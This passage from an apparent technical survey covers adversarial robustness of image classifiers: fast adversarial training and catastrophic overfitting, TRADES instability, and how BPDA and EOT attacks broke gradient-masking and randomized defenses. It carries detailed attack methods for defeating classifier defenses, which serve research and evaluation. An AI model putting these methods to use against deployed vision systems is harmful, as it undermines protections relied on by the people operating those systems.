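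Ensemble training also made the gradients more informative. With three finished networks, the single-step attack reached 18% of the best loss found, nearly the same share as on an ordinary network, and two gradient steps again did more damage than the random-step attack. But white-box multi-step and random-step attacks, which used the network's own weights, still caused about as many errors as before. Ensemble training had removed much of the masking, but most of the underlying weakness remained.

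Tramèr and colleagues aimed to defend against black-box attackers. In a 2017 competition, their Inception ResNet v2 network came first of 70 entries in the opening round, classifying 95.3% of the attacked images correctly, though the organizers had chosen easy images. The team then published the network's weights, and most of the final entries built on them. The eventual winner was accurate on average, but its accuracy dropped to 11.8% under some of the attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly altered images before passing them to the published network.

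### Fast training and catastrophic overfitting

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a handwritten-digit classifier on the random-step attack. The classifier resisted that attack more than 90% of the time but scored only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. Single-step training seemed unpromising until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, changed the random start. The earlier version first moved every pixel up or down by the same amount. Wong and colleagues instead moved each pixel by its own random amount within the budget, took one gradient step and clipped the result to the budget.

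On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the outcome depended on the starting point and the step size. Robust accuracy here is the percentage accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

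With general techniques for speeding up training, a network reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes on one graphics processor. The original PGD training had taken about 80 hours on the same hardware, but most of that difference came from these techniques. PGD training that also used them took 17 minutes, and a longer PGD run reached 50.69%.

Wong and colleagues showed that the robustness from single-step training was real for small digit classifiers at a budget of 0.1. They used formal verification, so masking can't explain the result. After single-step training, 96.8% of the test images had no adversarial example within the budget, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

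Wong and colleagues called the failure in the table's first and last rows "catastrophic overfitting". Unlike in robust overfitting, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. Stopping the first row's run just before the collapse kept robust accuracy at 38.86%, but clean accuracy was then only 71.14%.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked one collapse during training. Around the 23rd pass over the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Testing with FGSM alone would have missed the collapse and suggested that robustness had doubled.

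They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. FGSM finds the worst change exactly when the gradient is constant throughout the budget. During the collapse, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass over the data, so the gradient at an image was no longer a good guide to the gradients around it.

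A random start raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel forced to the edge of its range, which removes that variety. Robust accuracy hardly changed, at 50.64% compared with 50.48%.

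Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the average change, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With early stopping in both runs, FGSM with no randomness and a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, nearly the same as the 45.60% with random starts.

Catastrophic overfitting doesn't even require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, one of which had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify such filters in deep networks, so they proposed a general penalty called GradAlign:

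1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

Here η is a random change within the budget. The penalty prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but it made FGSM training about three times slower.

### Newer remedies and explanations

Researchers have since proposed many other remedies. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, such as adding more random noise or adapting the step size to each image. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast methods on the same ResNet-18, without extra data. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack in 7,027 seconds. LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training, reached 49.99% in 2,605 seconds. GradAlign reached only 47.99% on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, it took longer than the PGD training it was meant to replace.

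Some of the methods are still unreliable. Over three runs that differed only in random seed, the random-start method of Wong and colleagues averaged 43.09%, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. ELLE, which penalizes curvature in the loss, averaged 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give those figures. Against 50-step PGD, ELLE averaged 47.19%, so PGD missed most of the damage that AutoAttack found.

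Explanations of the collapse differ. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training images so that a network associates it with a certain class. FGSM computes each change from the correct label, so the change can carry a faint pattern typical of that class. A network can use this pattern to classify the attacked image without resisting the attack.

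One of their networks, trained at 16/255, scored 76.62% under FGSM but 0.00% under ten steps of PGD. Fine-tuning the collapsed networks on clean images helped only briefly. Zhao and colleagues had more success penalizing weights far from their layer's average. In the degenerate minimum, the attack merely becomes harmless, but if Zhao and colleagues are right, it can also help the network find the correct class.

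Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training, along with a running average of them. Between two successive snapshots, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a weaker PGD attack with three small steps climbed to 86%. With the averaged weights, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

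Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the model lost about three quarters of its robust accuracy along the way. This is what we would expect from the argument about two minima. The loss is about equally low at both ends, so minimizing it does not move the weights back.

The remedy is to replace the current weights with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best value. Pan combined this reset with a training loss that penalizes differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. No runs collapsed with the reset, compared with two of four CIFAR-10 runs without it. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset averaged 50.45%, about the same as for PGD training with weight averaging.

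There is little evidence for the reset itself, since only one of the four runs triggered it. On that seed, raising the threshold to ten points delayed the reset by one pass over the data, and the run ended at 7.94%. Pan acknowledges that four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. One collapsed run also kept a high PGD accuracy on the held-out images, so the reset would not have caught it. The method also cannot fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights.

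### TRADES and its resemblance to logit pairing

More attack steps make a degenerate minimum less likely but don't rule it out. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, usually trains against ten. Its designers split the errors under attack into two parts. Some images are wrong even without an attack, and others are right but lie so close to the decision boundary that a change within the budget can flip them. The training loss has one term for each part:

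L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The attack therefore searches for the change that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the clean image, regardless of the correct label. The weight β sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

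The divergence is smallest at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.031, Zhang and colleagues reported that training with β = 1 gave 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, while β = 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the robust accuracies by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

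An earlier method, adversarial logit pairing, also penalizes a difference between the outputs for clean and attacked images:

α · L(f(x′), y) + (1 − α) · L(f(x), y) + ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ / λ

Here x′ is the attacked image, and α and λ are constants. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) recount in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that two groups re-evaluated logit pairing in 2018, and that researchers abandoned it because it could mask gradients. Zhang and colleagues had stressed that TRADES differs from logit pairing because it attacks the agreement between the two outputs rather than the label, and because its penalty follows from a theoretical bound on the error. Neither difference guarantees that the attack finds the worst change, so Li and colleagues checked whether TRADES could mask gradients too.

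### Unstable runs on CIFAR-100

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with β = 3 and a budget of 8/255. Two runs that differed only in random seed gave very different results. All figures are percentages.

| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack alone | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

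A researcher who used PGD to choose between the two networks would have picked the one that was half as robust. Square Attack found far more adversarial examples on the unstable network than PGD did, even though Square Attack uses no gradients. This is strong evidence of masking.

Li and colleagues then repeated the training ten times with each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With a learning rate (the size of the weight updates) of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was as follows:

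| β | 128 images per batch | 256 images per batch | 512 images per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With 128 images per batch, lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.01 reduced the number of unstable runs at β = 3 from ten to none, but all ten runs at β = 1 were still unstable. Reducing the learning rate during training didn't stabilize β = 1 either. All three runs were unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

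With the standard setting, β = 6, only two of 50 runs on CIFAR-100 were unstable across all the batch sizes and learning rates, and none of the nine runs on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet were. Even with β = 1, only one of six runs was unstable on CIFAR-10, the dataset used in the original experiments. These results give little reason to distrust published TRADES figures for CIFAR-10 at β = 6. The risk is greater for someone who lowers β to gain clean accuracy on a dataset with many classes and tests the model only with PGD.

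### FOSC, self-healing and added noise

To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, which measures whether an attack has converged. If x is the clean image and xᵏ is the image after k steps of the attack, then

FOSC(xᵏ) = ε · ‖∇ₓL(xᵏ)‖₁ − ⟨xᵏ − x, ∇ₓL(xᵏ)⟩

The first term multiplies the budget by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The second multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient entry and adds up the results. The difference is how much more the attacker could increase the loss within the budget if the gradient were the same everywhere as it is at xᵏ.

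For example, suppose an attack with a budget of 0.03 has brightened both pixels of a two-pixel image by 0.03, and the gradient there is (2, −1). The first term is 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 and the second is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, so FOSC is 0.06. The second pixel is at the wrong end of its range, and moving it to the other end would raise the loss by about 0.06. When an attack works properly, its final FOSC is near zero.

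In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply around the 102nd pass over the data, while accuracy under PGD changed only slightly. In some later passes, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, as collapsed single-step networks do. But FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it would not have detected masking in a fully saturated network like the distilled ones.

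Li and colleagues trace the instability to the attack in TRADES, which targets the agreement between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. When they replaced this attack with ordinary PGD against the label and kept the rest of TRADES, the masking almost disappeared, though clean accuracy fell from about 53% to 50%. This weakens the comparison with logit pairing. Logit pairing also attacks the label, so the modified version resembles it more closely than TRADES does, but the modified version was stable.

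Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. In one, FOSC dropped to nearly zero in the 142nd pass, and clean training accuracy dipped slightly. The researchers suspect that an unusually difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of the jagged region of the loss surface.

Their remedy imitates such a batch. If FOSC exceeds a threshold after a pass over the data, the program adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next pass. On the seeds that had produced unstable networks, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in regular runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, because part of the earlier figure had come from masking. The program also does not save any network whose FOSC is above the threshold. Otherwise, choosing the snapshot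 with the best PGD accuracy would tend to select a masked one.

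## Thermometer encoding and image filters: defenses without a usable derivative

Unlike single-step training and TRADES, which can mask gradients by accident, some defenses do so by design. They put a step with no usable derivative in front of the network, such as rounding each pixel to a few levels. Backpropagation then can't pass a useful gradient back to the image, so FGSM and PGD fail. Attackers can get past such a step by using the derivative of a similar but smooth function instead. In 2018, this method lowered the robust accuracy of a defense called thermometer encoding from 50% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and also defeated a set of image filters.

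### The 2018 audit

Both results come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. They audited the nine papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. This excluded two defenses with mathematical proofs, as well as ensemble adversarial training, for which Tramèr and colleagues claimed only black-box security. One of the nine papers, by Ma and colleagues, proposed a way to detect adversarial examples and was not strictly meant as a defense.

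The auditors included every eligible paper, so they could not pick easy targets. They used the threat model that each defense's designers had chosen. The attacker knew the architecture, the weights and the defense, but not the outcome of any random choices made during classification. On ImageNet, they made the task harder by requiring each attack to produce a specific wrong class, chosen at random.

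The table gives the accuracy that remained. Budgets limit the change to any single pixel, except where "RMS" marks a limit on the root-mean-square change over the whole image.

| Defense | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Image filters | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005 RMS | 0 |
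| Detection by local dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | Handwritten digits | 0.005 RMS | 55 |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47 |
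| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15 |

The auditors count six of the seven defenses with obfuscated gradients as completely circumvented and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly circumvented. Some designers had also combined their defense with adversarial training, but the table shows each defense alone.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because a step has no derivative. Numerical errors can also cause them, as can a differentiable step whose gradient does not lead toward a higher loss. Stochastic gradients come from random choices made during classification, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as running a generative model many times before classifying. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of every step, and the product can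 shrink to almost zero or grow too large to use.

The detector by Ma and colleagues measures how far an input lies from its neighbors. It failed to recognize adversarial examples that the auditors had computed for the undefended classifier without taking the detector into account. The auditors had only made sure that the classifier was highly confident in its wrong answers.

### A pixel as a row of bits

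Thermometer encoding was the most impressive of the seven on paper. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, started from the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too nearly linear. To break the linearity, they replaced each pixel value x with l bits, where bit k is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6 but not 0.7, so its code is 1111110000. A brighter pixel has more ones, just as the mercury in a thermometer is higher at a higher temperature.

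An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can move this pixel anywhere between 0.629 and 0.691. No threshold lies in that range, so the code stays the same. But the attacker can raise a pixel of 0.69 to 0.721, which changes its code to 1111111000, the same as for a pixel of 0.8. The encoding therefore erases some small changes and enlarges others. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attacker could push about 56% of them across a threshold.

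But the gradient doesn't identify these pixels. Each bit is a step function of the pixel's value, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies by these zeros, so the gradient would be zero even in exact arithmetic. In the distilled networks, the gradient was tiny and became zero only because the computer rounded it.

Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary PGD would fail, so they designed an attack that works on the codes, called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). Under this attack, an encoded CIFAR-10 network kept 50% accuracy without adversarial training. Training against seven steps of LS-PGA raised the reported accuracy to 79.16%, compared with 50.00% for the best earlier defense. If that figure had been right, it would still beat the 73.71% of the network that leads RobustBench.

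### Backward pass differentiable approximation

The auditors' attack is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. It treats the two halves of a gradient computation differently:

1. In the forward pass, the attacker runs the image through the real model, including the real encoding, and computes the loss.
2. In the backward pass, the attacker backpropagates as usual, but at the step without a derivative uses the derivative of a smooth stand-in.
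3. The attacker changes the pixels a little in the direction given by this approximate gradient and starts again with the real model.

For thermometer encoding, the stand-in is

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For a pixel of 0.66, the stand-in gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding every positive number up to 1 recovers the real code. (The paper rounds the numbers down, which must be a slip, since that would make them all zero.) The stand-in has slope 1 for the first six bits and slope 0 for the others, so the gradient for this pixel is the sum of the loss's derivatives with respect to the six bits that are on. This gradient leaves out the bits that brightening the pixel would switch on, so it is only a rough guide, but it was good enough over many steps.

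The attack has to keep the real encoding in the forward pass. Against thermometer encoding, using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times less effective, probably because the attacker was then targeting a different model that receives intermediate values absent from the network's training.

BPDA reduced the accuracy of the encoded network without adversarial training to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, which is no better than an ordinary network. For the network trained against LS-PGA, the auditors first reproduced the 80% and then lowered it to 30% with BPDA. This is well below the 47% in the table for adversarial training alone, so adding the encoding made adversarial training less effective. The auditors attribute this to training only against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, which did not teach the network to resist stronger ones.

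Buckman and colleagues already had a result that pointed to the problem. Adversarial examples computed on a standard adversarially trained network reduced their own network's accuracy to 67%, whereas their white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. As in the substitute-model experiments, the greater strength of the transferred attack was a sign of masking.

### Thermometer codes without gradients

A threshold blocks every change too small to cross it, so a coarse encoding might offer some protection of its own. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, using models that store binary patterns in lookup tables. These models have no weights, so there is no gradient to mask or approximate.

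Their first bound counts the thresholds within ε of each pixel's value. If there are none, neither the code nor the prediction can change. Otherwise, the number of thresholds limits how many bits can flip, which limits how many table lookups can change. In the standard model, each class scores one point for every lookup that finds a familiar pattern. Changing one lookup can take a point from the winning class and give one to a rival, so the prediction cannot change if the winner's lead is more than twice the number of lookups that can change.

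On handwritten digits, with four evenly spaced thresholds per pixel, random changes of 0.1 to every pixel lowered accuracy only from 94.80% to 94.71%. Coutinho and colleagues also ran a search that needs only the model's scores. It picks a random pixel, pushes it just across a neighboring threshold, and mostly keeps the moves that reduce the correct class's lead. The total change was limited to a Euclidean length of 3. The search succeeded on 62.0% of images with one threshold per pixel, 90.0% with four and 95.0% with six. Clean accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across these settings.

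Adding thresholds lets an attack change the encoding of more pixels within the same budget. With a single threshold at 0.5, a black pixel must change by 0.5 to cross it, so a budget of 3 allows (3/0.5)² = 36 such changes. With six thresholds, the lowest is at 1/7, and the same budget allows 441. A coarse code therefore gives some protection here, but not nearly enough. Digits are a favorable case for the defense because 81% of their pixels are exactly 0. In a photograph, many more pixels would lie close to a threshold.

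The position of the thresholds also affects accuracy under noise. One of the models, BTHOWeN, places them closer together where values were common in the training data. The same random noise of 0.1 per pixel lowered its accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%. With evenly spaced thresholds and otherwise identical settings, accuracy under noise was 94.33%.

### Five image filters

The filters in the audit come from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017). Each filter had to destroy the attacker's changes but leave enough detail to recognize the object.

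Two of the filters, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, were already familiar. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, in this case eight (3 bits). JPEG compression describes small blocks of the image as sums of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. A third filter takes 30 random crops of the image, enlarges them and averages the network's predictions on them.

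Guo and colleagues put more hope in the other two. Total variance minimization randomly drops half the pixel values and then looks for the simplest image z that agrees with the rest:

min over z of ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here M is 1 for the values that remain and 0 for those dropped, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and TV adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. A faint, speckled perturbation raises TV, so the smoothest solution tends to leave it out. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a database of a million 5-by-5-pixel patches cut from clean ImageNet photographs. For each part of the image, the program finds the ten most similar patches and picks one at random. Every pixel in the result comes from a clean photograph, but the attacker can still influence which patches the program selects.

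The first results were good, especially after Guo and colleagues retrained the networks on filtered images. A combination of cropping, total variance minimization and quilting kept 51.51% accuracy under DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps toward the nearest decision boundary, compared with 1.84% for ensemble adversarial training. However, the attacker in these tests knew the network's weights but not the filter, while ensemble adversarial training has no component to hide from the attacker. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this favored their defenses. Even with this advantage, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction did poorly once the attacker had the retrained networks.

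They concluded that a strong filter should be "non-differentiable and randomized", and they saw an attacker's ability to differentiate the network as a disadvantage of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network is a counterexample, since it keeps much of its robustness even though attackers can differentiate it.

### Why the identity works as a stand-in

A filter g is supposed to return almost the image it receives, so g(x) ≈ x. The simplest stand-in is therefore the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

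∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the filtered image g(x)

The attacker filters the image, computes the classifier's ordinary gradient on the filtered version, applies that gradient to the unfiltered image, and repeats. The attacker can do this without analyzing how the filter works.

A slope of 1 can replace the true slope of 0 because it is the function's average slope. Bit-depth reduction with eight levels is a staircase of flat steps, each 1/7 (about 0.143) higher than the last, which climbs from 0 to 1 as the pixel goes from 0 to 1. For example, a pixel of 0.48 rounds to 0.429, but raising it by 0.03 takes it past the midpoint between two levels, so it rounds to 0.571.

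Putting this filter in front of the 100-pixel classifier from earlier helps little. The attacker again shifts every pixel by 0.03 against the sign of its weight. If the pixel values are spread evenly between the levels, about 21 of the 100 pixels cross to a neighboring level, and the filter removes the change to the other 79. But each of the 21 now moves by 0.143 instead of 0.03, lowering the score by 0.0143. Together they lower it by about 0.3, the same as without the filter. The true gradient is still zero for all 100 pixels, so FGSM would not find this attack.

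The auditors used the identity for JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, total variance minimization and quilting. For the filters with random choices, they also averaged the gradient over many random draws. Guo and colleagues had reported more than 60% accuracy for their strongest filters at the smallest budget they considered, a change whose length is 1% of the image's. The audit's attack reduced the strongest filter's accuracy to 0% at that budget, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of little more than one brightness step. According to the auditors, quilting's designers note that it may hold up better against an attacker who does not know exactly how the program builds the image, but that protection would depend on secrecy, which a white-box claim rules out.

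The identity also worked against PixelDefend, which cleans up the image with a generative model. The attack on MeanSparse described earlier was another form of BPDA.

### Quantized networks

Quantized networks also contain rounding steps, though not as a defense. Engineers who train them face the same problem as attackers, because both need derivatives. The standard solution is the straight-through estimator, which *StableQAT* (2026) describes as treating the rounding as the identity in the backward pass. This is BPDA with the identity as the substitute, as the 2018 audit points out, so anyone who trains a quantized network this way can use the same method to attack it.

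The most extreme case is a binary network, in which every weight is −1 or +1. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) attacked several on CIFAR-10 using 20 steps of PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. They then repeated the attack with rescaled logits, a fix that had already worked against distilled networks.

| Network | Binary parts | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD, rescaled logits |
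|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18 | Weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | Weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18 | Weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | Weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 0.01 |

Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Judged by plain PGD, the fully binary VGG-16 would be more robust than any CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, even though it had no adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack was still 59.26% with twenty random restarts.

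The main problem was again vanishing gradients. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute it to binary weights, which pass signals through the network poorly and can saturate the softmax. Other attacks confirmed that adversarial examples were plentiful. Examples transferred from a full-precision network lowered accuracy more than direct PGD did, and Square Attack cut the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binary weights to 0.41%. When they trained such a network adversarially, rescaling lowered its robust accuracy only from 41.34% to 40.67%, so its robustness was mostly real.

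Quantization does not always mask gradients. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in binary ImageNet networks, which usually keep their first and last layers at full precision and rescale the signal in between. Milder rounding can also leave gradients usable. *AERIAL* (2026) tested 8-bit versions of networks that classify recordings of brain activity. Direct attacks left 22.57% accuracy and attacks transferred from the full-precision version left 22.78%, so the direct attacks were about as effective as the transferred ones. When networks were also trained with the rounding, their gradients pointed in almost exactly the same direction as those of the full-precision network, with a cosine of 0.998.

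Defenses that use very low precision are harder to judge. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that image classifiers using 2-bit and 4-bit numbers kept more accuracy than full-precision ones under small perturbations, and gives two explanations. Rounding may absorb the perturbation, which would be real protection, or it may distort the gradient, which would be masking. Adversarial patches, which replace a small area of the image, still transferred well from a 32-bit model to the low-precision ones. This shows that the low-precision models remained vulnerable, but a patch changes each pixel it covers much more than a small perturbation does, so the result cannot show which explanation is right for small perturbations.

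Many newer systems that handle both images and text contain a similar step. They use a tokenizer, a network that converts a picture into a sequence of codes from a fixed list by replacing each internal vector with the nearest entry. The output changes only when a vector becomes closer to a different entry, so the derivative is again zero almost everywhere. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, ran AutoAttack with a straight-through estimator on FuseLIP, a model built on such a tokenizer. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, FuseLIP's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 2.6% at a budget of 2/255 and to 0.0% at 4/255.

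They could also avoid the problem by attacking the vectors before the replacement step. Pushing these vectors as far as possible from their original values usually changed the codes too. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then used this attack to adversarially train the tokenizer alone, without labels, which gave protection that the codes by themselves had not. With a training budget of 8/255, FuseLIP kept 69.0% accuracy at 2/255 and 48.8% at 4/255, while clean accuracy fell by only four points, to 89.6%.

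### Choosing the stand-in

BPDA can fail just as PGD does if it uses a poor stand-in. This matters most for spiking neural networks, whose units send a signal only when their input passes a threshold. Researchers train these networks with one of many smooth replacements for the threshold's derivative. According to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), evaluators commonly attack a network with the same replacement they used to train it, which can make the network look more robust than it is. Trying several replacements until one succeeds made attacks much more effective.

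*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) describes a related problem in spiking networks whose layers learn from local signals instead of an error sent back through the whole network. Gradients computed this way are a poor guide for attacks, which the paper presents as a source of obfuscation outside the audit's three kinds. This new category is debatable, because the audit's definition of shattered gradients already includes incorrect ones. The solution is the familiar one of computing the gradient on a surrogate model and using it to attack the original.

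## Randomized defenses, from random resizing to Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Randomized defenses randomly change the image or the network each time they classify something, so the attacker gets a gradient for a random choice that the defense will probably not repeat. Attackers get around this by averaging gradients over many random choices. In 2018, averaging lowered the accuracy of a defense based on random resizing from 32.8% to 0%. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a more elaborate defense from 2024, also relied partly on randomness. One version had 61.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 11.3% under an attack designed for this defense.

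### Expectation over transformation

Each time a randomized defense classifies an image x, it draws a transformation t from a distribution T and applies the network to t(x). The transformation might shift the image or switch off units inside the network. A white-box attacker knows T but not which t will come next. The gradient for a single draw reflects both weaknesses common to all draws and effects specific to that draw.

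Suppose the 100-pixel classifier from earlier now ignores a random half of the pixels in each draw, doubles the weights of the others, and decides by its average score over many draws. The example image's average score is still +0.2. In a single draw, the gradient is zero for about 50 pixels, so FGSM changes only the other 50. That lowers the average score by 0.15, to +0.05, so the class does not change. If the attacker adds up the gradients from ten draws, FGSM misses only the pixels that all ten draws ignored, about one in a thousand. It then changes nearly every pixel, and the average score drops to −0.1.

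This averaging is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. Athalye and colleagues had developed it in 2017 to make adversarial examples that survive transformations of the image, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applied it to defenses:

∇ₓ E over t in T of[ L(θ, t(x), y) ] = E over t in T of[ ∇ₓL(θ, t(x), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, tᵢ(x), y)

The equality holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attacker estimates that average from k random draws, takes one step of PGD, and makes k new draws for the next step. The random error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The number of draws needed depends on how much the gradients vary between transformations and hardly at all on how many transformations are possible, so a defense gains little from having thousands of transformations if they all resemble each other.

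PGD with many small steps does some of this averaging even at k = 1, because each step uses a new random draw. Averaging does not invalidate the guarantee of randomized smoothing, because that guarantee does not depend on gradients.

### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) put two random steps in front of an ImageNet classifier. The first enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330 pixels, and the second places it at a random position on a black 331-by-331 square. Together, the steps allow 12,528 combinations of size and position. The network needs no retraining, and on images it had classified correctly before, accuracy dropped by at most 2.7 percentage points.

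Attackers who ignored the random steps had little success. Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered the accuracy of an undefended Inception v3 to 0%, but accuracy on the same adversarial examples was 96.9% after random resizing and padding. Enlarging the images by a single pixel was enough to give 97.8%. The examples probably failed more because of the attack than because of the defense. The attack looks for the smallest change that fools the network, so its examples lie just across the decision boundary, and almost any disturbance can move them back.

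Xie and colleagues also tested the defense against an attacker who knows about the random steps and computes adversarial examples that fool 21 fixed patterns at once. Against the defended Inception v3, this attacker's most effective method was FGSM at a budget of 10/255, which left 32.8% accuracy. They wrote that the strongest attack would consider all 12,528 patterns, but that this was "computationally impossible" and "may not even converge". They combined the random steps with the ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues had published and came second of 107 teams in the 2017 competition, where the published network alone ranked 56th.

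An attacker can sample from the 12,528 patterns instead of using them all. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the attack on 21 patterns had overfitted to those patterns. EOT draws new ones at every step, so only changes that work on most patterns build up. It reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, smaller than the 10/255 (0.039) used for the 32.8% figure, even though an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten random draws.

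### Stochastic activation pruning

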